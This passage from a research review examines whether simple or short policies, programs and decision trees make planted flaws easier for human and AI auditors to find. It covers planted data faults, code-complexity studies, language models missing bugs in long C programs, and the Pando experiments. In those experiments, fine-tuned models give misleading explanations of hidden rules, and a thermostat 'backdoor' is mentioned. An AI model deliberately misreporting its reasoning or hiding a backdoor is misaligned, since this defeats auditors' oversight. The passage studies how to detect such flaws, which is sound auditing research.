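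Accepting most policies is also more reasonable when flaws are rare. Participants didn't know how many specifications were flawed, while a real auditor often has some idea. Siu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't accept them all.

Detailed explanations may make people more willing to accept an answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged whether a model had correctly translated a question into a database query. They were right about 70% of the time when the translation was correct, and significantly less often when it was wrong. Participants who saw only the model's confidence score did worse than others on correct translations but better on incorrect ones. The paper suggests that more detailed explanations were more persuasive, which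 would mean they changed how often people accepted a translation more than how well people could tell right from wrong. Detailed explanations would have looked harmful in an experiment with only incorrect translations and helpful in one with only correct translations. However, the confidence score was itself a useful clue, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the detailed explanations.

An auditor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they missed something. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, with no significant difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers. Training made people more accurate, but it didn't help them recognise their own mistakes.

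There is little evidence that simplicity itself creates false confidence. In the first apartment experiment, people trusted the two-feature model with a visible formula a quarter of a point more, on a five-point scale, than the eight-feature black box. The second experiment found no significant difference in trust.

### A spike at age 38

Professionals also miss planted flaws in models they can read. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, and planted faults in its data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average age. Programmers often fill in missing values with the average. The model then learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to have high incomes.

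Six of the data scientists used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

Each contribution can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one input, so people can look at the curves one at a time. The curve for age has a sharp spike at 38. The other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a black-box model's prediction among its inputs.

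| Fault in the data | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of job listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The detection rate was 25%, even though the researchers asked about the relevant column each time and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

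Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and with less mental effort. About half saw charts with rearranged input names, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. In this group, people who used the additive model were less confident than SHAP users that the model was reasonable, so the more readable charts seem to have made people more sceptical. But the additive model's users were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data or the model, or to rate the model as unready for use. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because SHAP was explaining a different model.

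In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) reused two of the faults and added a group with no explanation tool. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| | Correct answers | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 19.7 |
| Charts of an additive model | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts of a black-box model | 42% | 4.6 |
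| Interactive tool for an additive model | 41% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool for a black-box model | 42% | 4.6 |

People without a tool, who had to read documentation and write code, did best. The researchers conclude that the charts encouraged people to settle for an answer that looked good enough. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people stayed accurate on larger decision sets by taking more time, but people using the charts here seem to have spent less time than they needed. Within each kind of tool, it made little difference whether the model was additive or a black box.

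Most of the questions were about ordinary features of the model, so these scores are not detection rates. But people who thought the data contained errors tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.30), and people who were more confident in their answers tended to do worse (−0.25).

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) retested the age fault and found that explanations helped. They split 80 crowd workers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different type of information. The workers practised on 15 examples, with feedback, and then judged whether each of 15 new datasets had the fault. They were right 64% of the time with an additive model and 67% with SHAP, but only 41% when they saw just the model's predictions, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

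The most likely reason the results differ is that Chen and colleagues taught people what to look for, while the earlier participants had to realise for themselves that a spike at 38 was suspicious. The warning in the apartment experiment similarly pointed people to the odd feature of the case. In both experiments, a hint about the flaw made a readable model more useful, or at least less harmful.

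Chen and colleagues also trained programs to spot the fault from the same information. With explanations of 1,000 predictions from an additive model, a program was right every time, so the crowd workers missed a flaw that was fully visible in their charts. With an explanation of only one prediction, the program was right 65% of the time, so some flaws can't be found reliably in a single case, however well the auditor understands it.

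### Predicting, noticing and repairing

People can often predict a model's behavior without knowing how it works, by assuming that it does what they would do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, using 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants could predict even some algorithms built on large language models, but they had trouble with some very simple ones, such as those that count certain terms.

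According to Popowski and colleagues, an algorithm is predictable if it uses a concept that people know, if the concept forms a single idea, and if people apply it in the same way as the algorithm. For example, most people can predict whether a language model will say that a post is about politics, even though the model has billions of parameters. This is evidence against proxies based on size. It is also a reason not to treat good predictions as a sign of a good audit. Someone who predicts a policy by imagining what a sensible person would do will be right on ordinary inputs but wrong where a flaw makes the policy do something else.

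In the apartment experiments, for example, people who couldn't see the formula expected the model to account for the extra bathrooms. They were wrong about the model but had a better idea of what it should have predicted, which earns no credit on a simulation test.

People can even repair a flaw without identifying it. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) is a small study of tools for adjusting the components of an image classifier. One task involved a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture misleads the classifier. One participant corrected the classifier's answer on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the component responsible. If researchers scored audits only by repair, as Rachum and colleagues propose, this would count as a success.

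## Do code length and complexity predict whether bugs are found?

Software engineers have scored programs for complexity since at least the 1970s, and have tested these scores on many more people than researchers have for learned policies. The scores predict fairly well how long people take to understand code, but poorly whether they understand it correctly. There is much less evidence about finding bugs. Language models miss more bugs in longer programs, but it isn't clear whether human reviewers do too.

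### Scoring five lines of code

This Python function turns on a building's heating if any room is below 16 °C.

```
def heat(rooms):
    for temp in rooms:
        if temp < 16:
            return True
    return False
```

The most basic measure is lines of code. Researchers usually leave out blank lines and comments, and this function has five lines.

Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. The calculation uses a graph with a node for each block of code and an edge for each way the program can pass from one block to another. A function whose graph has *E* edges and *N* nodes scores *E* − *N* + 2. The heating function has five nodes (the loop, the `if`, the two `return` lines and the exit) and six edges, so it scores 3. Adding 1 to the number of decisions (the loop and the `if`) gives the same score.

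Halstead's measures are based on counts of symbols. In the formula for Halstead effort given earlier, the product of the first two factors is the program's difficulty, and the product of the last two is its volume. Below its first line, the heating function uses four different operators (`for`, `if`, `<` and `return`) a total of five times, and five different variables and constants a total of six times. Its volume is therefore about 35, its difficulty is 2.4, and its effort is about 84.

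Cognitive complexity is a newer measure from SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools. As Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) explain in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, each break in the linear flow of the code, such as a loop or a condition, adds 1 to the score, plus another 1 for each level of nesting around it. In the heating function, the loop scores 1 and the `if` inside it scores 2, for a total of 3.

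Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity differ when code branches without nesting. Muñoz Barón and colleagues give examples of a function that collects prime numbers with an `if` inside a loop and a function that chooses between three outcomes of a slot machine. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 3 by the usual formula (the paper's figure gives 2 for the first, apparently because it doesn't add the final 1), but the first has a cognitive complexity of 3 and the second only 1.

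Like the flipped leaf in the earlier decision tree, a bug in code can leave all these scores unchanged. If someone indents the last line of the heating function to line up with the `if`, the function checks only the first room, and the other rooms could freeze. But a complexity score might still predict how likely a reader is to notice such a bug.

### Time, errors and opinions

Most experiments with code test whether people understand it, which is only the first step from simplicity to finding flaws. Participants usually work out what a piece of code will output or answer questions about it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested a measure called cognitive complexity by combining ten experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. If the measure works, people should take longer over code that scores as more complex, answer fewer questions about it correctly, and rate it as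 harder to understand.

| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

Complexity correlated strongly with how long people took but only weakly with whether they answered correctly. In some experiments, people did better on more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people made up for the difficulty by taking longer, as Lage and colleagues' participants did with decision sets. Complexity might therefore matter most to auditors who have a fixed amount of time.

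*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) had a more discouraging result. None of the 121 code measures it tested, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, had a rank correlation stronger than 0.16 with any measure of understanding. In the study, 63 students and professional developers each read up to eight Java methods from a set of 50. They clicked a button when they understood a method, then answered three questions about its names and the other code it used. In an earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations, ten code measures had at least a weak correlation with the time participants took. Only one did with 444 evaluations, so most of the earlier correlations were probably due to chance.

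Combining the measures helped a little. The best statistical model's predictions correlated at 0.37 with the share of questions people answered correctly, but were typically off by about one question out of three. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, and the average reading time was less than two and a half minutes.

These two papers conflict less than they seem to. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each piece of code before looking for correlations, which removes most of the differences between readers. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, those differences were at least as large as the differences between methods. Reading times had a standard deviation of about 185 seconds when different people read the same method, compared with about 162 seconds when the same person read different methods. A complexity score may therefore predict which functions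 take longer on average but be little help in predicting how long a particular auditor will need.

The papers also report correlations on different scales. A rank correlation of 0.16 would be about 0.25 on the scale Muñoz Barón and colleagues used. Scalabrino and colleagues used only methods of 30 to 70 lines, to avoid trivial and overwhelming ones. This restriction left less room for length to make a difference.

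Scalabrino and colleagues also measured how often people wrongly thought they understood a method. In about 20% of evaluations, participants said they understood the method but answered at most one of the three questions correctly. That was nearly 30% of the evaluations in which they said they understood. No measure had a correlation above 0.11 with these mistakes, so a low complexity score wouldn't give auditors a reason to trust their own sense of understanding.

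Complexity predicts developers' opinions of code better than it predicts whether they find bugs. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, asked 216 developers with up to four years of experience to rate how understandable 12 Java classes were. More complex classes got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.38 for cyclomatic complexity, which dates from 1976, and −0.33 for cognitive complexity, a newer measure. The newer measure was therefore no better. They cite a study by Lavazza and colleagues that also compared the two measures and found that neither was clearly better.

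Brain scans may help explain what makes code hard to read. Peitek and colleagues (*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, 2021) scanned 19 people while they read short pieces of code, and compared the results with more than 40 measures of code complexity. They found that longer text demanded more attention and a larger vocabulary put more strain on working memory. If so, lines of code and Halstead's count of different symbols could measure separate kinds of difficulty. But the evidence from scans isn't consistent. In an earlier experiment by Peitek's team, which used only 12 pieces of code, lines of code had the weakest correlation with concentration, according to Muñoz Barón and colleagues.

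### Confusing code can be very short

Counting lines treats every line as equally hard, but some tiny fragments are much more misleading than others. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) call these misleading fragments "atoms of confusion". They took candidates from code already known to be confusing and tested them by asking 73 people to work out by hand what the code would do.

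*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students and 14 patterns. For seven of the patterns, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake when the code contained the pattern. These effects are among the largest in this field, and code length can't explain them because the patterns are the smallest pieces of code that cause the confusion.

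Known patterns include the conditional operator, which writes an if-else statement as a single expression, and implicit type conversion, in which the language automatically changes a value from one type to another. The one-line thermostat, the shortest of the three versions shown earlier, depends on implicit conversion, so it would be a good place to hide a bug. A training algorithm that rewards short programs could produce more code like this.

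In ordinary code, length may still be a rough guide to the number of these confusing patterns. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found an average of one every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, or about four per 100 lines. It also found a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes. This fits the idea that confusing code causes bugs, but doesn't show that reviewers miss more of the bugs in it.

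### Separating complexity from length

Most complexity measures increase as code gets longer, because extra lines usually bring extra decisions and symbols. When complex code is difficult, its length may therefore be the reason. Many of the measures also capture nearly the same thing. Scalabrino and colleagues removed 48 of their 121 measures because each had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with another measure.

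A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related among programs of the same length. Let *r*_CT be the correlation between complexity and time, *r*_CL the correlation between complexity and length, and *r*_LT the correlation between length and time. Then

partial correlation = (*r*_CT − *r*_CL × *r*_LT) / √((1 − *r*_CL²)(1 − *r*_LT²)).

Suppose *r*_CT is 0.54, as in Muñoz Barón and colleagues' analysis, and the other two correlations are both 0.7, a value invented for this example. The partial correlation is then (0.54 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.10, so length would account for almost all the apparent effect of complexity. Their analysis didn't control for length, so the real partial correlation could be much higher or lower.

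This matters mainly to someone who wants to make a policy easier to read. If length is the real cause, reducing the policy's nesting without reducing its number of lines won't help. Someone who only wants to predict reading time can simply use length.

Length causes a different problem in studies of real bugs, because longer programs tend to have more of them. Researchers often try to correct for this by dividing the number of bugs by the amount of code. Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, for example, studied inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But the density of bugs that inspectors find is the product of two unknowns:

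bugs found per line = bugs present per line × detection rate.

If inspectors find fewer bugs per line in long programs, they may be missing more, or there may be fewer to find. Planted flaws solve this problem because the researchers know how many there are.

### Do reviewers find fewer bugs in complex code?

Only one of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined asked people to find a bug. In that experiment, 72 professional developers worked with six pieces of C# code whose cognitive complexity ranged from 1 to 4. It contributed data on how long people took but not on whether they succeeded, so the analysis doesn't show whether complexity affects how often people find bugs.

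Experiments with planted flaws often use only one program, so they can compare reviewers with each other but can't show whether the reviewers would have found more in a shorter program. For example, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerable code that the researchers had added to one web application, Anchor CMS.

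Esposito and colleagues came closer to testing complexity. Their participants rated the 12 classes and also said whether each had a design, coding or other problem. Experts had already agreed that ten of the classes had at least one problem. This table groups the classes by cyclomatic complexity.

| Classes | Cyclomatic complexity | Participants who reported a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Six more complex classes with problems | 37 to 130 | 60% to 75% |
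| Four simpler classes with problems | 2 to 35 | 28% to 46% |
| Two classes without problems | 6 and 7 | 19% and 25% |

People reported problems more often in the more complex classes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if simplicity helped them find flaws. Across the ten classes with problems, the rank correlation between complexity and the share of people who reported a problem is about 0.87. This is evidence against Esposito and colleagues' conclusion that how understandable a class is has no bearing on whether people see a problem in it.

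This result doesn't show that complexity makes flaws easier to find. The problems occurred naturally and differed from class to class, so the complex classes may have had more obvious ones. In two of those classes, excessive complexity was itself one of the problems. People may also assume that long, tangled code has something wrong with it. Testing this would have required a complex class without problems, but both clean classes were small. If people do assume this, a tidy policy might get less scrutiny than an untidy one with the same flaw.

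The reviewers also differed widely, with some reporting a problem in every flawed class they judged and others in none. This variation makes it hard for a small experiment to detect an effect of complexity unless each reviewer sees both simple and complex code.

How people search for bugs may matter more than the code itself. Porter and Siy studied why some inspections find more defects than others, and concluded that better detection techniques would help more than better-organised inspections. Developers who miss a well-known vulnerability can often find it once someone warns them that it is there. A warning made a similar difference in the apartment experiments.

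### Language models miss more bugs in longer programs

The best evidence on length and detection rates comes from automated auditors. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 500 questions about whether C programs of up to 400 lines had certain properties, such as always finishing or never using memory incorrectly. Half of the programs violated the property in question, and the researchers balanced flawed and sound programs at each length. They removed the comments, which might have given away the answer.

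All 14 models did worse on flawed programs with more than 100 lines than on flawed programs overall. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| | Flawed, all lengths | Flawed, over 100 lines | Sound, all lengths | Sound, over 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0 | 82.8 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
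| Mistral Large 3 | 50.2 | 12.5 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 34.9 | 90.7 | 89.3 |

Most models did about as well on long sound programs as on short ones. Mistral Large 3 did slightly better on the long ones because it called almost every long program sound. Anyone who tested these models only on sound programs would have concluded that length hardly matters.

Detection rates also varied at least as much between models as they did with program length. On flawed programs with more than 100 lines, they ranged from 12.5% to 84.9% across models. Current rates should be higher, because most of these models answered without first reasoning step by step, and stronger models have come out since.

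Length may not be the whole reason for the decline. The five properties were about equally common among the long programs, so a different mix of properties can't explain it. But the long programs had different bugs from the short ones, and those bugs may have been harder to find. There were also only 48 flawed programs with more than 100 lines. A better test would add irrelevant code to a short program without changing its bug. Bashir and colleagues added useless lines to game-playing policies but didn't test whether a language model could find flaws in them.

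The effect of length also depended on the kind of bug. For overflows, in which a number becomes too large for its variable, Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate was 85.5% overall but only 52.5% on programs with more than 100 lines. For data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it, the rate was 96.5% overall and 100% on the longer programs. These numbers are rough because there were only eight to ten long programs for each kind of bug, but a single curve relating length to detection would not fit every kind of bug.

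Very short programs can be hard too. Half of the models wrongly said that one short loop always finishes. The loop has two numbers and runs as long as both are positive:

- If the first number is smaller, it swaps them.
- If the first number is larger, it makes the second equal to it.
- If they are equal, it subtracts 1 from the first.

The program loops forever if it starts with 4 and 5, even though it looks as if it counts down to zero. It goes to 5 and 4, then 5 and 5, then back to 4 and 5.

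Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44%, the model that missed the violation had not considered the case that triggers the bug. Longer programs usually have more cases to consider, so this kind of mistake could explain the decline, but the percentages aren't broken down by program length. In another 27%, the model noticed the bug and then dismissed it. For example, one model saw that a program wrote 41 bytes into a space for 40, but decided this was acceptable. The data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 made a similar mistake.

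In another 8%, the model's error was to treat what can happen as what must happen, for example by inferring that a loop always finishes because it can finish. Siu and colleagues suspected that people made the same mistake with the capture-the-flag rules.

Bayer and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models. They trained it on 3,208 bug records from a tool that explores a program's possible paths without choosing specific inputs, and let the trained model reason before answering. These are its detection rates by program length.

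| | Up to 25 lines | 101 to 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.8% | 30.4% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 91.7% | 57.1% |

The trained model found more bugs at both lengths, and its detection rate fell by 35 percentage points between them, compared with 50 for the original model. But the share of bugs it missed grew about fivefold, from 8.3% to 42.9%, while the original model's grew less than fourfold. Whether training made the model less sensitive to length therefore depends on whether we compare the percentage-point drop in detection or the relative growth in missed bugs.

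Reasoning also increased the computation needed to check long programs. The trained model often reached its output limit before giving an answer, especially on programs with more than 200 lines. People can usually make up for complexity by taking more time, but tripling the model's limit raised its overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and it still failed to finish 10% to 14% of the tasks.

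### From programs to learned policies

For decision trees, two of the software measures are familiar proxies. A tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 tests, so its cyclomatic complexity is *L* when we write it as nested if-else statements.

A decision tree's cognitive complexity is the sum of the depths of its leaves, if each `else` adds 1, as in SonarSource's rules. Replacing a leaf at depth *k* with a new test that has two leaves raises both quantities by *k* + 2. The new `if` adds *k* + 1 to the cognitive complexity and its `else` adds 1, while the sum of the leaf depths loses *k* and gains 2(*k* + 1). The thermostat's tree, for example, has four leaves at depth two, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4 and its cognitive complexity is 8.

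The research on code therefore somewhat supports using the sum of leaf depths to predict how long people take to read a tree. But nine of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined used only code with a cognitive complexity of 16 or less, and the highest score in the tenth was 46. A complete tree with 16 leaves scores 64, so even a modest policy is outside the range these experiments tested.

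Learned policies also lack some of the things that help people read code. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about what makes code understandable. All five mentioned good names, and four mentioned comments. A learned policy has no comments, and although its inputs may have names, its intermediate quantities usually don't. A programmer can often guess what a function does from its name and then check the guess, but a reader of a learned policy has to work out its meaning line by line. Extra length may therefore slow them down more than it slows readers of ordinary code. Learned policies also tend to contain many different thresholds, which could strain working memory, as Peitek and colleagues found a large vocabulary does.

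In other ways, learned policies can be easier to read. A decision tree repeats one simple kind of test and has no loops, so it avoids many of the patterns that confuse programmers. It also has no misleading names or outdated comments.

Detection rates for code probably still overstate how often auditors would find flaws in learned policies. Bayer and colleagues told the models which property to check, and a memory error is a bug in any C program. The thermostat's humidity backdoor, however, is valid code and is a flaw only because it conflicts with the thermostat's purpose.

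## Does decision-tree depth predict whether an AI auditor recovers a hidden rule?

Depth predicts an AI auditor's average performance well, but the auditor's results vary so much among trees of the same depth that it predicts performance on any one tree poorly. The evidence comes from *Pando*, the closest thing so far to a direct test of a simplicity proxy. It varies the size of a hidden rule while keeping the auditor, the number of examples and the kind of task the same. The auditor has to work out what a policy does, but not whether anything is wrong with it, so the experiment tests whether simpler policies are easier to simulate, but not whether being able to simulate a policy helps an auditor find its flaws.

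### Training 720 models to follow hidden rules

Each language model in *Pando* recommends cars, recommends films, or decides whether to violate a safety policy. For each decision, the model sees ten facts, called fields. Five fields, such as a car's brand (Toyota or BMW), have two possible values, and the other five, such as its price, are whole numbers.

The researchers made each model as follows:

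1. They chose a depth *d* from one to four and picked *d* of the ten fields at random.
2. They built a complete tree, in which every path tests all *d* fields once. Each test splits the inputs roughly in half.
3. They gave each leaf a random yes or no, but required the whole tree to say yes to between 40% and 60% of inputs.
4. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 inputs with the tree's answers. They kept the model only if it then got more than 95% of new inputs right.

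There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of depth, job and method of training the model to explain itself (there are three methods). The rule is encoded in the model's weights, so an auditor can't read it directly, even with white-box access.

The auditor sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 uses them to state a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those 90 answers that match the model's. Half of the 100 inputs get a yes, according to *Pando*'s code page, so guessing would score about 50%.

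### Accuracy falls at every step

This table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for models that received no training in explaining themselves.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Vote among trees that fit the examples | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| Copying the most similar example | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 |

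With examples alone, the auditor beat guessing by about 44 points at depth one but by only 7 at depth four. At depth four, it did no better than a program that copies the answer from the most similar of the ten examples.

Relevance patching was the best white-box tool. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the model's choice between yes and no, and the auditor adds up these scores for each field. Relevance patching helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell by 36 points between depth one and depth four.

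Relevance patching helped the auditor find the right fields more than it helped it predict answers. At depth four, the auditor with examples alone named 27.5% of the relevant fields, and half of the fields it named were relevant, compared with up to 40% if it had picked at random. With relevance patching, it named 46% of the relevant fields, and 81% of the fields it named were relevant. Its prediction accuracy rose by less than four points, probably because a tree of depth four has 15 tests and 16 leaves, and knowing the fields doesn't reveal the thresholds or the answers.

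A simpler tool from the same family, which measures how sensitive the model's choice is to each word, also helped, averaging 77.9% across the four depths compared with 75.0% for examples alone. The remaining white-box tools did no better than examples alone. *Pando* suggests this is because they mostly show what the model represents rather than what it uses to decide. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but less than 2.5% for tools outside its family.

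A more skilled auditor would probably not have done much better with the same examples. The voting program in the table generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit all ten examples, and predicts by majority vote. It is built to look for the right kind of rule, an advantage GPT-5.1 lacked, yet it never scored more than three points higher than GPT-5.1.

Ten examples are too few to determine a deep tree. If each of 16 leaves receives an equal share of inputs, ten random examples miss any given leaf (15/16)¹⁰ = 52% of the time. Even an auditor who knew every test in the tree and only had to fill in the answers would have to guess on about half of new inputs, averaging 74% accuracy. For a tree of depth three, the same calculation gives 87%.

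### More examples and better explanations

The effect of depth must therefore depend on how many examples the auditor gets. With 50 examples instead of ten, an auditor who knew every test in a depth-four tree would average 98%. *Pando* tested between 3 and 50 examples, and every method improved with more of them. The benefit of relevance patching shrank from about ten points with three examples to less than five with ten.

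True explanations can help too. The researchers trained a third of the models to give the real reason after each answer, such as "yes, because" followed by the tests on the path through the tree. They trained another third to give a misleading reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. To get an explanation, they gave the model its answer followed by "because" and let the model finish the sentence. This table gives average accuracy across all four depths.

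| | No explanation training | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

True explanations raised accuracy by about nine points, more than any white-box tool did. Misleading explanations lowered it by about two points, and auditors who saw them named more of the irrelevant fields they mentioned. Relevance patching worked about equally well in all three cases, so it is most useful when an auditor has reason to distrust the model's explanations.

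*Pando* also proves a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. For the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

The auditor was wrong 18% of the time even when it was given true explanations. The auditor saw only the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each explanation, so it probably missed the end of many explanations from deeper trees.

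These effects are all smaller than the 37-point difference between depth one and depth four. That comparison depends on the range of depths the researchers chose, but it suggests that a policy's size matters at least as much as the auditor's tools when an AI auditor tries to recover the policy from a few examples.

### Trees that are simpler than they look

The auditor's accuracy differs widely between trees of the same depth, which the averages don't show. The margins of error in *Pando* imply that depth accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy when the auditor has only examples. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because the auditor can propose a different rule each time it runs, but much of it comes from other differences between the trees.

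Wang and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between depth and effective complexity in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed the 80 car-buying models without explanation training. To estimate how complicated each rule really was, they looked for the best rule that used only one field:

best single-field accuracy = the highest share of the 100 inputs that any one-field rule gets right.

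A high score means low effective complexity. If a model buys every used car and no new ones, its best single-field accuracy is 100%, even if its tree tests many other fields. The score is slightly too high for complicated rules, because the best of many one-field rules will usually beat 50% on 100 inputs by luck.

The last column of this table shows how many trees should depend on just one field if every test splits the inputs exactly in half and every permitted set of answers is equally likely. That column is not from Wang and colleagues.

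| Depth | Average best single-field accuracy | Models that one field fully explains | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 | 9% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 | 0.02% |

The expected share at depth two comes from counting the possible rules. A tree that tests brand and condition has four leaves, and two must be labeled "yes" to keep the answers balanced. There are six ways to choose those two. In four of them, the answer depends only on the brand or only on the condition. The other two are "exclusive or" rules, such as buying only used Toyotas and new BMWs, where knowing just the brand or just the condition doesn't help predict the answer.

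A depth-two tree in *Pando* is therefore usually either as easy as a depth-one tree or much harder. If the auditor scored 94.4% on the easy trees, as it did at depth one, and guessed on the rest, it would average about 80%. It actually averaged 83.9%, so most of the decline from depth one to depth two could come from the harder third of the trees.

Standard programs for learning decision trees also do poorly on exclusive-or rules. They add one test at a time, choosing the one that most improves their predictions, but no single test helps with an exclusive-or rule. According to *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021), such a program may build a very deep tree before it predicts better than guessing, even though a tree of depth two is enough.

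Wang and colleagues then compared models with rules of the same depth. The rank correlation between best single-field accuracy and the auditor's accuracy was 0.76 when the auditor had only examples. Across nine methods, it ranged from 0.46, for the program that copies the most similar example, to 0.78. With relevance patching it was 0.59, perhaps because a rule's complexity matters less when a tool picks out the right fields.

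These correlations are strong evidence that depth misses something important, but they are partly built in, because best single-field accuracy and the audit use the same 100 inputs. If one field gives the right answer for 85% of those inputs, an auditor who finds only that field will score about 85%. Best single-field accuracy may therefore predict how much credit a partly correct rule earns, more than whether the auditor finds the full rule.

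Best single-field accuracy also can't replace depth as a predictor. Between depths two and three, it fell by less than three points on average, while the auditor's accuracy fell by 19. Depth predicts accuracy across levels because deeper trees have more answers to learn and are less likely to collapse into one field. Within a level, all trees have the same number of answers, and depth can't distinguish those that have collapsed from those that haven't.

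### Two trees of depth three

Wang and colleagues' two trees of depth three, described at the start of this reference, are extreme examples. Both have seven tests and eight leaves, so they get the same score on every proxy based on size. All nine methods perfectly recovered the tree that depends only on whether the car is used, but they averaged 63% on the tree that depends on brand, seats and price.

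It isn't clear, however, how complicated the harder tree is. In Wang and colleagues' diagram of it, the best single-field rule uses price and is right only about 56% of the time. But in their later case study of the same tree, BMWs get a no 84% of the time and Toyotas get a yes 85% of the time. A rule based on brand alone would then be right about 85% of the time, and the gap between 85% and 56% is too large to be chance. The 56% may be a mistake, since it matches the score of a price rule that auditors often proposed. If so, the auditors did much worse than the best single-field rule, and that rule's accuracy would not explain why they found this tree hard.

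In the case study, Wang and colleagues retrained the model to follow the same tree while keeping more of its general abilities. They then repeated the audit with the same ten examples and the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Before the retraining, four of five runs produced a rule based only on price. Afterwards, four of five used both brand and price, and typical accuracy rose from 56% to about 77%. Neither depth nor effective complexity changed, so the difference must come from how the model learned the rule, though this is a single model chosen as an illustration.

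Luck also affects how well an auditor does. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching auditor five times on another tree of depth three, which tests fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The five rules it proposed were 47% to 87% accurate, and none mentioned horsepower. The most accurate rule relied partly on price, which the tree doesn't use. An auditor can therefore predict a policy fairly well while being wrong about how it works. On a tree of depth one, all five runs found the right rule.

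### An auditor that prefers simple rules

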